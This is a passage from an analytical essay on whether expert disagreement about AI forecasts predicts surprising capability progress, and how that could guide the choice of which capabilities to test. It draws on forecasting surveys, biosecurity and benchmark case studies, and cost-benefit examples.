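| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | A quarter of superforecasters at 60% or more for 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
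| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | Group medians of 3 to 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| FrontierMath by 2030 | 75% | 23% of experts at 90% or more | 40.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Self-driving share of trips, 2027 | 7.3% | One superforecaster at 2.2% | Not yet due |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales, 2040 | 25% | Middle half 10–50% | Not yet due |

Only the Millennium and LiveCodeBench questions can be judged so far, and the Millennium question only if we treat the Millennium solutions as the outcome. Experts disagreed on both questions, and both brought early surprises, which fits the thin-knowledge hunch. But no question on which experts agreed can be judged yet, so we can't tell whether disagreement mattered or whether AI would have beaten the panel's forecasts in mathematics and coding anyway.

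The METR question might eventually provide the missing comparison, but it cannot count as a case of agreement without the spread of individual forecasts. The groups' medians for the end of 2026 were close, but the groups also had similar medians on the Millennium question, where individuals were far apart.

### Why the first results favour early surprises

As with the Metaculus questions about AI, faster progress than forecast can be detected sooner than slower progress. GPT-5.2 showed within weeks that the 2026 forecast for LiveCodeBench was too low. If progress had stalled, we would not know until the end of the year that the forecast was too high.

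Fast-moving subjects also produce results sooner. A company can quickly run a new model on a coding benchmark, but one panellist said the median drug takes more than ten years to get through US approval. The first questions judged are therefore mostly about tasks on which AI is improving fast.

This can create a link between disagreement and surprise where none exists. Suppose a panel answers 40 questions. Experts agree on 20, all with one-year deadlines, and disagree on the other 20, all with ten-year deadlines. In each group, five questions bring an early surprise in the first year. After that year, we can judge all 20 agreed questions, so their rate of early surprises is 25%. We can judge only five of the disputed questions, the ones that brought surprises, so their rate appears to be 100% when it is also 25%.

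LEAP's questions partly fit this pattern, because experts' forecasts tend to spread out as the deadline gets further away. The middle half of forecasts for AI's share of US electricity consumption ran from 5% to 10% for 2030 and from 8% to 19.7% for 2040. A fair comparison therefore needs questions with the same deadline, judged only after it has passed.

Repeated questions offer a partial check in the meantime. In the spring of 2026 the panel again forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved, and the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.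 But while 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, 11% lowered it by that much, so some of the original spread may have been noise. This question is about AI's impact on society, though, so it doesn't show how stable disagreement about particular capabilities is.

The first sizeable group of questions with a common deadline will resolve at the end of 2026. The five questions cover LiveCodeBench, the METR time horizon, the capacity of the largest data centres, the value of AI companies per employee and the share of junior staff among technology companies' new hires. They will resolve then however fast or slowly AI progresses, which removes the bias towards early surprises. But only the first two measure what AI can do, and detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 such questions.

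## Surprises nobody disputed, and disputes without a surprise

Too few forecasts have resolved for a proper statistical test, so people often argue from memorable cases. A case can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The table below sorts cases by whether experts disagreed beforehand and whether the outcome was a surprise. It includes only cases where forecasts made before the outcome show how much the experts disagreed.

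| | Surprise | No surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagreed | Millennium Prize Problems (early); beginners using AI in a laboratory (late) | Radiologists' jobs; FrontierMath in 2025 |
| Experts agreed | Virology troubleshooting (early); MATH in 2022 (early) | ARC Prize 2025 leaderboard |

Every cell has at least one case, so experts can disagree without a surprise following, and a surprise can follow when they agree. Some placements are debatable. FrontierMath, for example, belongs in its cell only if we combine answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 result.

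### Experts agreed about virology and were wrong by years

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most participants predicted that AI would first match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then ran the comparison and found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey. If participants expected to wait at least five years and the actual wait was about six months, the log ratio is at least +3.3, about as large as for the Millennium Prize.

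The experts agreed more on whether the abilities in the survey would arrive soon than on when they would arrive. Most expected dates between 2030 and 2040, and *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent also chose a date after 2030. The range from 2030 to 2040 is 5 to 15 years from early 2025, a ratio of three. In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, the ratio between the upper and lower quartiles was larger than three for 11 of the 17 tasks. By the standards of AI forecasting, the experts therefore agreed fairly closely, though not unanimously, that the abilities would not arrive soon.

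### A laboratory trial fell short of every group's forecast

A second biology study had the opposite result. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 beginners either internet access alone or internet access plus several language models. It then counted how many could complete three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

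| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the other two groups, so all three groups expected far more success with AI than the trial found. The 5.2% is only about four people, so luck played a part, but even the upper end of the 95% interval is only about 13%. This was a late surprise, and anyone who had treated the disagreement as a warning of unexpectedly fast progress would have been misled.

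Much of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the virologists was about how well beginners would do without AI. The superforecasters' medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, and the virologists' imply 10. If we measure disagreement by the points AI was expected to add, the case moves to the bottom row of the table, because the groups agreed that AI would help and it made no detectable difference. If we use ratios, the groups disagree again, since the superforecasters expected the success rate to double and the virologists expected it to rise by a third.

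### Forecasters agreed about a leaderboard and were probably right

Correct forecasts that nobody disputed rarely make news, but forecasting sites record them. In *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the top score on the contest's public leaderboard at the end of August 2025. The contest was built on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything an AI system has seen before. The question closed on August 1. The 124 forecasters had a median forecast of 24%, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from 22% to 26.7%.

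A combined distribution this narrow means that the forecasters agreed. A wide one could mean that they disagreed or that each of them was unsure, so the site's public summaries can show agreement but not disagreement.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the contest's final top score as 24%. That score comes from a separate set of private puzzles, so it doesn't resolve the Metaculus question, but it makes a large surprise in August unlikely.

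This forecast was easy because people could see the leaderboard and had to look only a month ahead, but it was little help in predicting the following year's results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best private score in the 2026 contest was 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Before that, one trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, had bet that nobody would claim the prize, calling the gap between the earlier 24% and the required 85% "enormous".

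### Radiologists disagreed about their jobs, and nothing dramatic followed

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), which recounts his forecast, gives the average US radiologist's salary in 2025 as $571,000. One person's forecast can't show whether experts disagreed, but radiologists themselves were surveyed in 2018.

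In *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (2019), Codari, Melazzini and colleagues asked members of the European Society of Radiology how AI would affect their profession over the next five to ten years. Of the 375 who expected it to affect job opportunities, 58% expected more jobs and 42% expected fewer. Respondents were more evenly divided about the work of writing reports, with 256 expecting less of it and 248 expecting more.

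So far the larger camp has been right, at least in the United States. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and that the government expects radiology employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

This is the weakest case in the table. Only 2.8% of the society's members answered, the job figures come from a different continent than the survey, and the ten years don't end until 2028. Employment also depends on both how many scans doctors order and what AI can do. Gans, an economist who heard Hinton's remark in person, separates the prediction about AI from the advice to stop training people. The job figures suggest the advice was bad, but they don't show whether AI now reads scans better than radiologists.

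### Famous cases that don't qualify

The board game Go is often cited as an AI advance that nobody saw coming. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Two months earlier, after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, the Future of Life Institute (2016) wrote that most AI researchers had expected to wait close to a decade for such a result. But the institute was describing those expectations after the result was known.

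The forecasts made beforehand are less clear. David Levy, a specialist in computer games, recalls in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had long predicted a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, noted that progress had slowed and expected programs to match the best players "eventually". Two forecasts, only one of which gives a date, are not enough to measure agreement.

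Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks like an even bigger surprise. The benchmark puts AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. When Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced it in March, the best models scored below 1%. On September 3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one adapted to the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 70.3% and 100%, respectively.

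Yet this result, though somewhat early, was not very surprising. In June, traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* put the chance of a 50% score at 15% before July and 52% before 2027. A straight line between those two points gives about 28% by September 3. Few people traded in this market, and its prices don't show how much they disagreed, so the case can't go in the table.

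People don't agree on how the dispute over whether larger language models would learn to reason ended. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra built compact symbolic models of the rules of unfamiliar environments. Someone who expected language models to learn reasoning could count this as a success. But Marcus, a longtime critic of relying on scale alone, called the same finding "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), having argued for years that AI needs such symbolic models. Without criteria set in advance, we can't say which side should have been surprised.

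Self-driving cars may qualify later, because the LEAP panel's forecasts of their share of US ride-hailing trips are for 2027 and 2030. Older disputes about self-driving cars could also count if somebody matched dated forecasts to a clear outcome.

### Why memorable cases mislead

People choose memorable cases after they know the outcome. The virology result is well known because AI reached that level so early, but the same study asked about thirteen possible AI capabilities. When the institute published its findings, it reported that AI had reached one of these levels and had probably reached another. A fair test has to include all thirteen capabilities, whether or not AI had reached them.

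People easily forget disputes that end without a surprise. Hinton's remark still appears in news stories ten years later, but few people have heard of the survey in which radiologists disagreed about the future of their profession.

Selective memory can create a false link between disagreement and surprise. Suppose experts disagree about 50 tasks and agree about another 50, and 20 tasks in each group bring a surprise. If people remember 15 of the surprises that followed a public argument but only 5 of the others, three-quarters of the surprises they remember will have followed a dispute, even though both groups had the same rate of surprise. If "nobody saw it coming" makes the better story, people may remember more of the undisputed surprises, which would make the blind-spot hunch look right instead.

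People can also misremember the forecasts themselves. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* finds that people commonly exaggerate the hype implied by some of the best-known AI predictions from 1956 to 1973. Statements of surprise can also mislead, because journalists have less reason to interview someone who expected roughly what happened. Planned Obsolescence, for example, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years and was caught "completely" off guard by recent progress.

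### When most tasks beat the forecast anyway

Even a complete list of cases can mislead if surprises are common. Suppose AI beats the forecast on 70 of 100 tasks. Experts disagreed most about 40 of the tasks, so we flag those, and 28 of them beat the forecast. Being right 70% of the time sounds impressive, but the tasks we didn't flag did just as well:

| | Beat the forecast | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
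| Flagged | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Two rates reveal the problem:

hit rate = flagged tasks that beat the forecast / all tasks that beat the forecast

false-alarm rate = flagged tasks that did not / all tasks that did not

Here the hit rate (28/70) and the false-alarm rate (12/30) are both 40%. Flagging 40 tasks at random would give the same rates on average. Disagreement predicts surprises only if the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate. A high hit rate alone isn't enough, because flagging every task would make both rates 100%.

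If 33 of the 40 flagged tasks beat the forecast instead of 28, the hit rate would be 47% and the false-alarm rate 23%. A result at least this good would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence of a link. That calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, which they usually aren't. We would also have to decide how much disagreement to flag before looking at the outcomes, since otherwise we could pick the cut-off that gives the best result.

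Expert disagreement is a less reliable signal when surprises are rare. If only 10 of 100 tasks beat the forecast, a 47% hit rate and a 23% false-alarm rate would produce about five correct flags and 21 false alarms. A flagged task would still have an 18% chance of beating the forecast, nearly twice the 10% average.

We don't have enough real data for this kind of test. Of the 17 tasks in the 2019 survey of AI researchers, we know that six came early (if we count playing Atari games) and two came late. If we flag the seven most disputed tasks, we catch three of the six early ones, a hit rate of 50%, but we also flag both late ones, a false-alarm rate of 100%. The other nine tasks could still count either way.

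AI scores also seem to beat forecasts often on some kinds of task. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI analysed, the final score was above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. Anyone who picked one of the five at random and predicted that its score would beat the forecast would have had an 80% chance of being right.

The base rate probably varies by field as well. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra scored ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. Cotra had given five tasks an 80% chance and five harder tasks a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady pace. By mid-August, AI had done about four on a generous count. It was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics and roughly on track in video and in planning events such as weddings.

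This could create a false link between disagreement and surprise. If experts disagree more about mathematics and AI is improving quickly at it, AI will beat forecasts more often on disputed tasks even if disagreement has no predictive value. A better test would compare disputed mathematics tasks with undisputed ones. Cotra also notes that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, so the base rate depends partly on which tasks people choose to forecast.

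### What the undisputed surprises had in common

Even when forecasters agree, a surprise might be more likely if they all relied on the same starting point or the same past examples. On MATH, everyone saw a very low score that had barely improved as models grew.

But forecasters who share a starting point aren't always surprised. Everyone forecasting the ARC Prize leaderboard could see the same scores, and they were probably right. Shared reasoning can also make forecasts too high. Some forecasters of SWE-bench Verified in the 2025 survey argued that benchmark scores usually reach their maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thought the argument was sound, but the final score was below the median forecast.

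A new training method is another possible cause. ARC Prize (2025) links a 2024 jump in scores on its original benchmark to the arrival of reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), AI reached 85% in December 2024, while the median forecast at the time had been July 2026. Only four people had made a forecast, so this case can't go in the table either. OpenAI's o3, one of these systems, later matched the virologists too.

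The arrival of reasoning systems doesn't explain every surprise. Google's Minerva made its jump on MATH in 2022, before those systems arrived, by combining several improvements. The laboratory trial took place after they arrived, but AI still helped less than people expected. New methods are also hard to use as a warning, because their importance is often clear only after the results are in.

The surprise may also come from a lack of recent attempts. On the virology test, nobody had compared AI with the teams of virologists until after the forecasts. Something similar may have happened with Atari games. The median answer in the 2016 survey gave only a 10% chance that AI could learn to play all of them by 2021. AI Impacts' *Atari early* later judged that the task was probably feasible already, on the grounds that a well-resourced lab could develop such a system within a year. But few large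 companies seem to have tried Angry Birds, and that milestone arrived late, so a task nobody has tried recently may be either easier or harder than experts think.

The two biology studies suggest another explanation, that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its effect in practice. But AI companies' revenue, which depends on people paying to use AI, was nearly twice the 2025 survey's median forecast.

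None of these explanations fits every case, but a repeat of the laboratory trial would test the idea that a shared starting point causes surprises. After learning the 2025 result and seeing one another's forecasts, most of the same forecasters predicted what would happen if Active Site ran the trial again with newer models. Parry and colleagues report that the median forecast for 2026 was a 7% success rate with AI, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. The forecasters now agree closely, and they all start from the 2025 result.

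## Using disagreement when choosing which capabilities to watch

People choosing which AI capabilities to test this year must decide before the 85 or so forecasts needed to show whether disagreement is a useful warning have resolved. They can still use disagreement to choose, as long as they know roughly how much a test costs and how much harm being caught unprepared would do.

### From forecasts to a test

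A team choosing which capabilities to watch can start with a fixed list of tasks and a fixed group of experts. Before the experts discuss the tasks, each gives a forecast, a short reason and any recent results they know about. The team can then check for noise, for example by splitting the group in half at random and seeing whether the same tasks divide the experts within each half.

The next step is to plot the individual answers. Suppose 40 experts estimate the chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to replicate a machine-learning paper without help. If 28 answer between 5% and 20% and the other 12 between 60% and 80%, there are two camps, and it is worth finding out why the 12 think this is so likely.

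The faster camp doesn't deserve extra trust just for expecting faster progress. AI Futures Project found that people with shorter and longer timelines were about equally accurate in the 2025 forecasting survey. The 12 deserve more weight only if they have evidence about this particular task. If they mention an unpublished result or a new training method, somebody can look into it. But if they are optimistic about every task, or have a looser idea of what "without help" means, their forecasts are weak evidence about this one.

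Written reasons are often too short to settle this, so it helps to ask what would change each expert's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that such questions were nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests taking someone else's chain of reasoning and putting your own probability on each step. The step where your probability differs most from theirs is the one to investigate.

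The next step is to choose a trigger, an observation that will start a full test. For the replication task, it might be seeing a model get a published paper's code running and reproduce one of its results. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy response, because thresholds are hard to specify and people argue about what crossing one means. AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, with little change in policy. A trigger that only starts a test avoids most of this problem, since people still decide how to respond to the result.

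The timing of tests matters as much as the trigger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes the standard approach, in which evaluators look for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear before the dangerous one. This fails if the dangerous ability follows too quickly or arrives without the precursor. If the precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability and safeguards take two months to prepare, a test has to fall within two months of the precursor's appearance. Testing every six months gives a one-in-three chance of that, while testing every two months guarantees it.

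Finally, it helps to write down the forecasts, the disputed tasks and the triggers before testing anything, so that somebody can score the rule later. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) gives an example of strict scoring, though only for small training runs. It predicts when a simple pattern-copying circuit will form inside a language model, and measures how much warning each prediction gives. To count false alarms, it uses 18 runs in which changes to the data or the model's design prevented the ability from appearing. The method raised no false alarms, but a method with a 15% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 18 runs. Scoring expert disagreement requires the same kind of negative case, so disputed tasks need to be followed even when nothing happens on them.

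### When a weak signal changes the decision

Let C be the cost of checking a task, L the loss from being caught unprepared, and p the probability of an early surprise. If a check always prevents the loss, it is worth doing when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C / L

If a check prevents only half of the loss, the threshold doubles.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, 10 of which will bring an early surprise, and each surprise costs an unprepared organisation $4 million. Experts disagree about 25 of the tasks, including five of the 10 surprises. A disputed task then has a 20% chance of an early surprise and an undisputed task about 7%. This is a weak signal, with a correlation of 0.19 between dispute and surprise. The table adds the cost of the checks to the losses from surprises that nobody checked for:

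| Cost of one check | C / L | Check nothing | Check the 25 disputed tasks | Check all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 5% | $40 million | $25 million | **$20 million** |
| $500,000 | 12.5% | $40 million | **$32.5 million** | $50 million |
| $1 million | 25% | **$40 million** | $45 million | $100 million |

Knowing which tasks experts dispute only helps if a check costs between about $270,000 and $800,000, because C/L is then between 7% and 20%. Checking everything is cheapest if each check costs $200,000, and checking nothing is cheapest if each costs $1 million.

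We don't know whether disagreement is even as informative as it is in this example. If it has no link to surprise, the 25 disputed tasks would contain only 2.5 surprises on average, and testing them at $500,000 each would bring the total cost to $42.5 million, $2.5 million more than doing nothing. If the link is as strong as in the example, testing them saves $7.5 million. Testing is therefore a reasonable bet for anyone who thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the link is that strong, and that otherwise there is none. That chance would have to be higher if disputed tasks might bring fewer surprises than undisputed ones.

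A capability that all experts consider unlikely can still be worth checking for. Suppose they all give a 1% chance that AI will soon be able to guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, and being unprepared would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $1 million check is easily worth it. If experts disagree about another task, but the chance of a surprise is 20% and the loss would be $1 million, the expected loss is only $200,000. Tasks should therefore be ranked by pL/C, where p is the probability of a surprise, L is the loss from being unprepared, and C is the cost of the check. Disagreement matters only if it changes the estimate of p.

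A weakness of this reasoning, as Sarma and colleagues point out, is that anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough catastrophe. Excessive precaution also does harm that is harder to see, such as creating rules that only big companies can afford to follow. One way to limit the expense is to start with cheap tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, recommends a tiered approach that saves the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for cases where earlier results justify them.

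### How disagreement compares with other warnings

Sarma and colleagues rate growth in computing power, capital investment and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust signals of how soon advanced AI might arrive, and specific predicted dates as weak ones. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate. None of the robust signals helps much in choosing which tasks to watch. Rising investment, for example, doesn't show whether AI will master laboratory work or hacking first.

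Benchmark trends have the same problem when researchers combine many tests into one number, as Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have sped up as much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the apparent acceleration may partly come from how benchmarks measure progress.

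Trends on individual benchmarks are more specific, and simple extrapolation has roughly matched human forecasters where there were enough past scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of extrapolating. Some predict a score directly from computing power or release date, while others first predict a model's general ability. But a trend is only useful while the benchmark can still separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer do, and that keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this.

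The first score above zero on a hard benchmark can come years before models become good at the task, or only weeks before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a benchmark on which scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, which led many people to expect years more of slow progress. On FrontierMath, by contrast, o3's large jump came within two months of the first low scores. Part of the reason, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is that a score of 0% can't distinguish a model that is far from solving the problems from one that almost can, and that models pass quickly through the middle range where scores are most informative. A first non-zero score is therefore a good reason to test more often, though it doesn't reliably indicate when the ability will arrive.

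Direct testing gives the best evidence about what an existing model can do, and it is how researchers discovered that o3 had already matched the virologists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that thorough testing could catch an ability to help with misuse even if it appeared suddenly, but that tests of today's models can't reliably predict what future ones will do. Researchers also have to decide what to test first, and expert disagreement can help them choose.

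People with access to unreleased models may know the most. Hassabis was roughly right about the date in his statement about the Millennium Prize. But one success doesn't establish a track record, and nobody seems to have publicly scored insiders' forecasts task by task. Sarma and colleagues also note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions about it, so their forecasts and spending aren't independent evidence.

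AI systems can now forecast almost as well as professionals on general questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. The remaining gap could easily be due to chance, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result, but many questions in that benchmark come with a market price, which most AI tasks lack. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were given, and none clearly beat it.

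AI forecasters may raise too many false alarms about AI progress, because some measures of AI ability are growing faster and faster. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested language models on forecasting quantities with this kind of growth when it might suddenly stop. In simulated epidemics, more capable models forecast stronger continued growth, so they missed by more when it ended. When the growth was linear, the more capable models did better. One model wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation might stabilise, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Scoring the forecasts as yes-or-no questions hid the problem.

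Adding more AI forecasters doesn't necessarily help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten. In the price forecasts discussed earlier, disagreement among AI models gave no useful warning beyond that of a no-change baseline.

### Looking for an informed minority

Sometimes experts disagree because a few of them know something that the others don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to detect this. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

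For example, many people think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict that few people will answer Harrisburg, but more people give that answer than predicted.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose 30 of 100 experts think that AI will be able to do a task by 2028, because they have seen an early result that few others know about. On average, they expect 25% of the group to say yes. The other 70 expect 10% to say yes. The average prediction is:

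0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 10% = 14.5%

Since 30% actually say yes, about twice as many as predicted, "yes" is the surprisingly popular answer even though most experts said no.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most relevant to AI. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price, and a vote counts that shared assumption once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 artwork as expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. AI experts who all assume that breakthroughs are rare could make the same mistake.

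The method has done less well at predicting the future. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested it on sports and elections. Among all students predicting American football games, it was right 51.4% of the time, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. It slightly outperformed a majority vote among people who scored well on a football quiz (60.2% against 59%), and also among politically knowledgeable people predicting elections and basketball fans predicting games. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight outperformed both methods in all three studies.

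For AI tasks, the biggest limitation of the surprisingly popular method is that it needs an informed minority. It finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to measure. It could also mislead. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, respondents overestimated their colleagues' faith in scaling up existing methods, so the surprisingly popular answer was that scaling would not be enough. That result may only show that researchers misjudged one another.

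When a question won't resolve for years, nobody can check until then whether the minority was informed or just unusual. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes scoring such forecasts by asking top forecasters to predict one another's judgments. This gives quick feedback, but it rewards people for knowing what their peers think, which might discourage someone with new evidence from giving an unpopular forecast.

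### What institutions do now

No government, company or institute appears to choose its tests by how much experts disagree. The government-backed *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI will probably improve across many specialised fields by 2028–2030 but that experts disagree about how much and how soon. It doesn't use this disagreement to rank which capabilities to test first.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must estimate when their models might reach riskier levels of capability. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a European Commission taskforce has discussed combining these estimates into an industry-wide forecast. If the taskforce publishes only the combined forecast, readers won't see the disagreements most worth asking about, such as one company expecting a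 capability two years before its competitors do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the institute's new dashboard of weekly forecasts by a group of AI models. The models estimate the risk of various catastrophes and how that risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. These forecasts could help estimate L, the loss from being unprepared, but they don't identify which capability will arrive early.

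AI companies mostly rely on test results. Sarma and colleagues describe company safety frameworks that require stronger protections once a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

### Is it worth using?

The best argument for using disagreement is that it takes little effort to collect and the experts on each side give reasons that somebody can investigate. It is also available for tasks that have no benchmark. In the Millennium Prize dispute, the optimists cited a specific company and an approximate date, so somebody tracking capabilities could have followed this up without accepting anyone's probability estimate. Waiting for experts to agree isn't a good alternative, because they may keep disagreeing until AI already has the capability.

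One argument against using disagreement to choose which capabilities to watch is that the comparison of 17 survey tasks showed no clear link between disagreement and later surprises. Experts also broadly agreed before the virology result, one of the most worrying surprises. A more basic objection, from the cost example, is that disagreement doesn't affect whether to test the most dangerous or the most trivial capabilities, because L is large enough to make a test worthwhile for the former and too small for the latter.

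That objection seems decisive for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons. Disagreement is more useful for the many capabilities in between, where a limited budget forces a choice between tasks that otherwise look equally important. Even there, disagreement should be used only to add tasks to the list, because expert agreement is too weak a reason to cancel a test.

### How people could game it, and what they might neglect

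Once disagreement determines which tasks get tested, people have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose 20 experts all give a task a 10% chance. If two of them switch to 90%, the standard deviation rises from zero to 24 percentage points and the task looks highly disputed. A company that wants less scrutiny could lower the measured disagreement by having its staff give forecasts close to the median.

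The interquartile range is harder to manipulate because it ignores a few extreme answers, but it also ignores extreme answers that are honest. A better defence is to keep the panel fixed, withhold individual forecasts until after choosing the tests, and give more weight to verifiable reasons. Sarma and colleagues warn of similar problems in markets, where wealthy traders can move prices on long-term questions that few people trade, and some have a financial interest in how soon people expect advanced AI.

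The surprisingly popular method can be manipulated in a different way. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that hardly anyone will say yes, which makes the actual support for yes look surprisingly high. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people partly for how accurately they predict others' answers, so that lying costs them money.

Complacency is probably a greater danger than manipulation. If an institute publishes a list of disputed capabilities, readers may assume that everything else is settled. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) describes a similar problem with benchmarks, where high scores on a flawed test make people wrongly confident that a question about capability is settled. It also warns that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulations go out of date faster than officials can revise them. A list of disputed tasks would go out of date in the same way, since a single new result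 can start or end a dispute.

Testing only disputed tasks would also make it impossible to tell how well the rule works, because nobody would know how many surprises it had missed. The simplest remedy is to test some undisputed tasks, chosen at random. In the cost example, five of the 75 undisputed tasks lead to an early surprise. Testing ten of the 75 gives about a 52% chance of finding at least one of those five, and testing 20 raises the chance to about 80%.
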